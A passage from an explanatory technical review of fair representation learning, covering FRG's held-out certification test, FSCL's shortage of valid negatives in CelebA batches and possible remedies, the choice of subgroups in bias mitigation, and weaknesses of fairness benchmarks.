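2. Train an encoder on the rest, choosing one that seems likely to pass.
3. Train an attacker to predict the sensitive attribute from the embedding.
4. Run the attacker on the data set aside, and calculate an upper confidence limit for its parity gap.
5. Release the encoder if the limit is at most $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

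The classifier with the largest parity gap is also the best detector of the attribute, so testing an attacker that predicts the attribute from the embedding can replace testing every later classifier. If an encoder fails the test, FRG doesn't try another, because with enough attempts one would pass by chance.

The amount of held-out data limits how small a gap FRG can certify. Suppose the held-out data contains 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the attacker labels about half of these people as women, and $\delta$ is 0.1. The margin of error is then about 3.7 points, so the attacker's measured gap must be below 4.3 points to certify a maximum gap of 8 points. With only 100 women and 100 men, no encoder could pass, because the margin alone is 11.6 points.

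Luo and colleagues trained FRG and six other methods on 20 random training sets from each of three collections of personal data, with $\delta$ set to 0.1. FRG stayed within the chosen limit at least 90% of the time and returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. The information penalty of Gupta and colleagues, which uses a contrastive estimate, met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. FARE, an earlier method with certificates, also stayed within its certified limits, but these were often several times larger than the gap the user wanted. Twenty runs give only a rough check of a 90% guarantee, since a method with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of 14%.

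The guarantee also assumes that the people in the test are a random sample of those on whom the system will be used, and that the attacker is the best possible one. FRG uses a trained attacker instead, so a stronger one could break the limit. A parity guarantee still holds if the labels of later tasks change, but a shift in the features or the sensitive attribute can invalidate it, as we would expect from the theorem of Lechner and colleagues. FRG's encoder in these experiments wasn't contrastive, but the same test could follow contrastive training.

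### When a batch has no valid negatives

FSCL has a more mundane problem, which is that a batch may lack the negatives the loss needs. When gender and age are both sensitive, the only valid negatives for an older man labelled unattractive are the 1,719 older men labelled attractive among CelebA's 162,770 training photographs. The chance that a random batch of 128 includes none of them alongside him is

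$$\left(1 - \frac{1719}{162770}\right)^{127} \approx 0.26$$

The program then has to skip him as an anchor. Another 35% of the time, the batch contains exactly one suitable man, and the encoder learns to separate the anchor from that one face.

In FSCL+, group-wise normalization magnifies the noise. A batch of 128 has about 48 photographs of young women labelled attractive. If it has only one photograph of an older man labelled attractive, that photograph gets the same total anchor weight as the 48 photographs of young women combined. The problem disappears when gender is the only sensitive attribute, because the smallest group then has about 15 photographs per batch.

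**Larger batches** are the simplest remedy:

| Batch size | No valid negative | Exactly one photograph to compare with | Updates per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26% | 35% | 1,272 |
| 256 | 6.7% | 18% | 636 |
| 512 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 318 |
| 1,024 | 0.002% | 0.02% | 159 |

A batch size of 512 nearly solves the problem but needs roughly four times the memory, and Park and colleagues trained on four graphics cards with 12 gigabytes each. The larger batch also means a quarter as many updates per pass through the data, so the learning rate and length of training would need retuning.

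Balanced sampling would draw 16 photographs from each of the eight groups, giving every anchor 16 valid negatives without a larger batch. But each pass would train the encoder on each of the 1,719 men about 12 times, and on each young woman labelled attractive only about once in three passes. Over 100 passes, each man would appear nearly 1,200 times, which could lead the encoder to memorise these men while making little use of much of the variety in the large groups.

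**A memory bank** stores embeddings from earlier batches and reuses them as negatives. A bank of 4,096 embeddings would include about 43 from photographs of older men labelled attractive, and storing them takes very little memory. However, the encoder has changed since it produced them, so they are out of date. Park and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a queue filled by a second encoder that changes more slowly, but this adds another network to run. If the bank reserved places for each group, the oldest embeddings would belong to the rarest groups, which need the bank most. With fewer than 1.4 new photographs of older men labelled attractive per batch, refreshing 64 reserved places would take about 47 batches.

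### Which groups should a method correct for?

Finer groups would be worth this trouble if they captured the cause of the unfairness, but a gap between two groups doesn't show that the grouping captures the cause. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) opens with a chest X-ray classifier that performed better for one sex. Balancing the data by sex didn't help. Later work found that the classifier was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which were distributed differently between men and women.

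They recreated this pattern in four datasets. In the X-ray version, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut is a pacemaker. Whether a patient has a pacemaker matches the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other, but the test data have no such correlation. They then applied four fairness methods, none of them contrastive, and varied only the categories that each method was told to treat equally. The table shows the average results of Group DRO and resampling, with separate accuracies for the two values of the attribute that corresponds to sex.

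| Categories the method uses | Lower of the two accuracies | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| Sex | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Sex and label | 69.9 | 7.4 |
| Random | 69.3 | 7.5 |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| Shortcut, label and sex | 79.2 | 2.0 |

Correcting for the shortcut halved the gap between the sexes, but correcting for sex didn't reduce it. The small increases in the gap after correcting for sex are within the variation between runs, but overall performance on the unbiased test also fell in 10 of 16 experiments that used sex alone. Resampling to balance the sexes changed nothing because the training data already had as many women as men. Resampling to balance shortcut and label reduced the share of examples that follow the misleading pattern from 87.5% to 50%.

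Splitting useful categories more finely did no significant harm, and the two methods still beat ordinary training when half the shortcut categories were mislabelled. A developer who is unsure which attribute matters therefore has some reason to include more attributes, provided the groups stay large enough to fill a batch.

The step calculation suggests that FSCL is particularly vulnerable to restricting negatives by the wrong attribute. Suppose it restricts them by sex when pacemakers are the real shortcut. Most of an anchor's positives share its pacemaker status and most of its same-sex negatives don't, so encoding pacemakers lowers the FSCL loss by about 1.15 per unit of step. With the similarities used earlier, it lowers the SupCon loss by about 0.30. FSCL would remove the incentive to encode sex but strengthen the incentive to encode pacemaker status, which causes the unfairness. Nobody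 seems to have tested this.

### What do the benchmarks measure?

Much of the evidence for FSCL and its rivals comes from predicting whether a celebrity is attractive. That label records annotators' opinions, and equalized odds can't detect any prejudice in them. Park and colleagues chose CelebA labels for the strength of their correlation with gender and age, not for their usefulness. They left out the most extreme cases, such as heavy make-up, which only 22 men in the test set wear, too few to measure their error rate reliably. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable test of whether a method can break a correlation, although it omits the strongest ones. Its results are weak evidence about fairness in hiring or lending.

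The sensitive labels are crude too, and often binary. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their 2022 paper uses an oversimplified binary notion of gender. Broad categories can also hide differences within them. Alloula and colleagues cite a study of clinical risk models in which performance often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them.

Hiding an attribute also appears to reduce accuracy less on balanced test sets, because a classifier can't score higher on them by guessing from the attribute. In the 2022 comparison by Shen and colleagues, all seven fairness methods raised accuracy on tweets, where the test set is balanced, but only Gate clearly raised it on biographies, where the test set is not balanced.

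Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, formalize this pattern as a theorem. They call a fair embedding effective if it removes sensitive information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it keeps everything useful for predicting the label at test time. An embedding can't be both when the training and test data have the same distribution. They argue that ordinary training keeps sensitive information only if it helps to predict the label, so removing that information must also remove something useful for prediction.

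Ordinary training discards less unneeded information than the premise implies. The network trained on nearly balanced blond hair data still revealed gender almost perfectly, although gender was of little use for the task. So an encoder may carry sensitive information that a method could remove without making predictions worse. But the argument is right that if gender adds information about the label in the test data, an embedding without it can't support equally good predictions there. The test data should be balanced if the correlation between gender and the label will be absent when people use the system, and should keep the original proportions if it will persist. Jones and colleagues complain that papers often leave that assumption unstated.

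Shen and colleagues chose each model by its combined accuracy and fairness on validation data, so every method needed sensitive labels for tuning, including any that could train without them. Choosing the best of many noisy results also makes a method look fairer than it is. SupCon's gap on attractiveness and gender varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If a researcher tried 20 equally fair settings with this much variation, the smallest measured gap would be on average about 2.4 points below the true one. Testing the chosen model on fresh data removes that error. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, several methods broke limits on fresh test data that they had met in validation.
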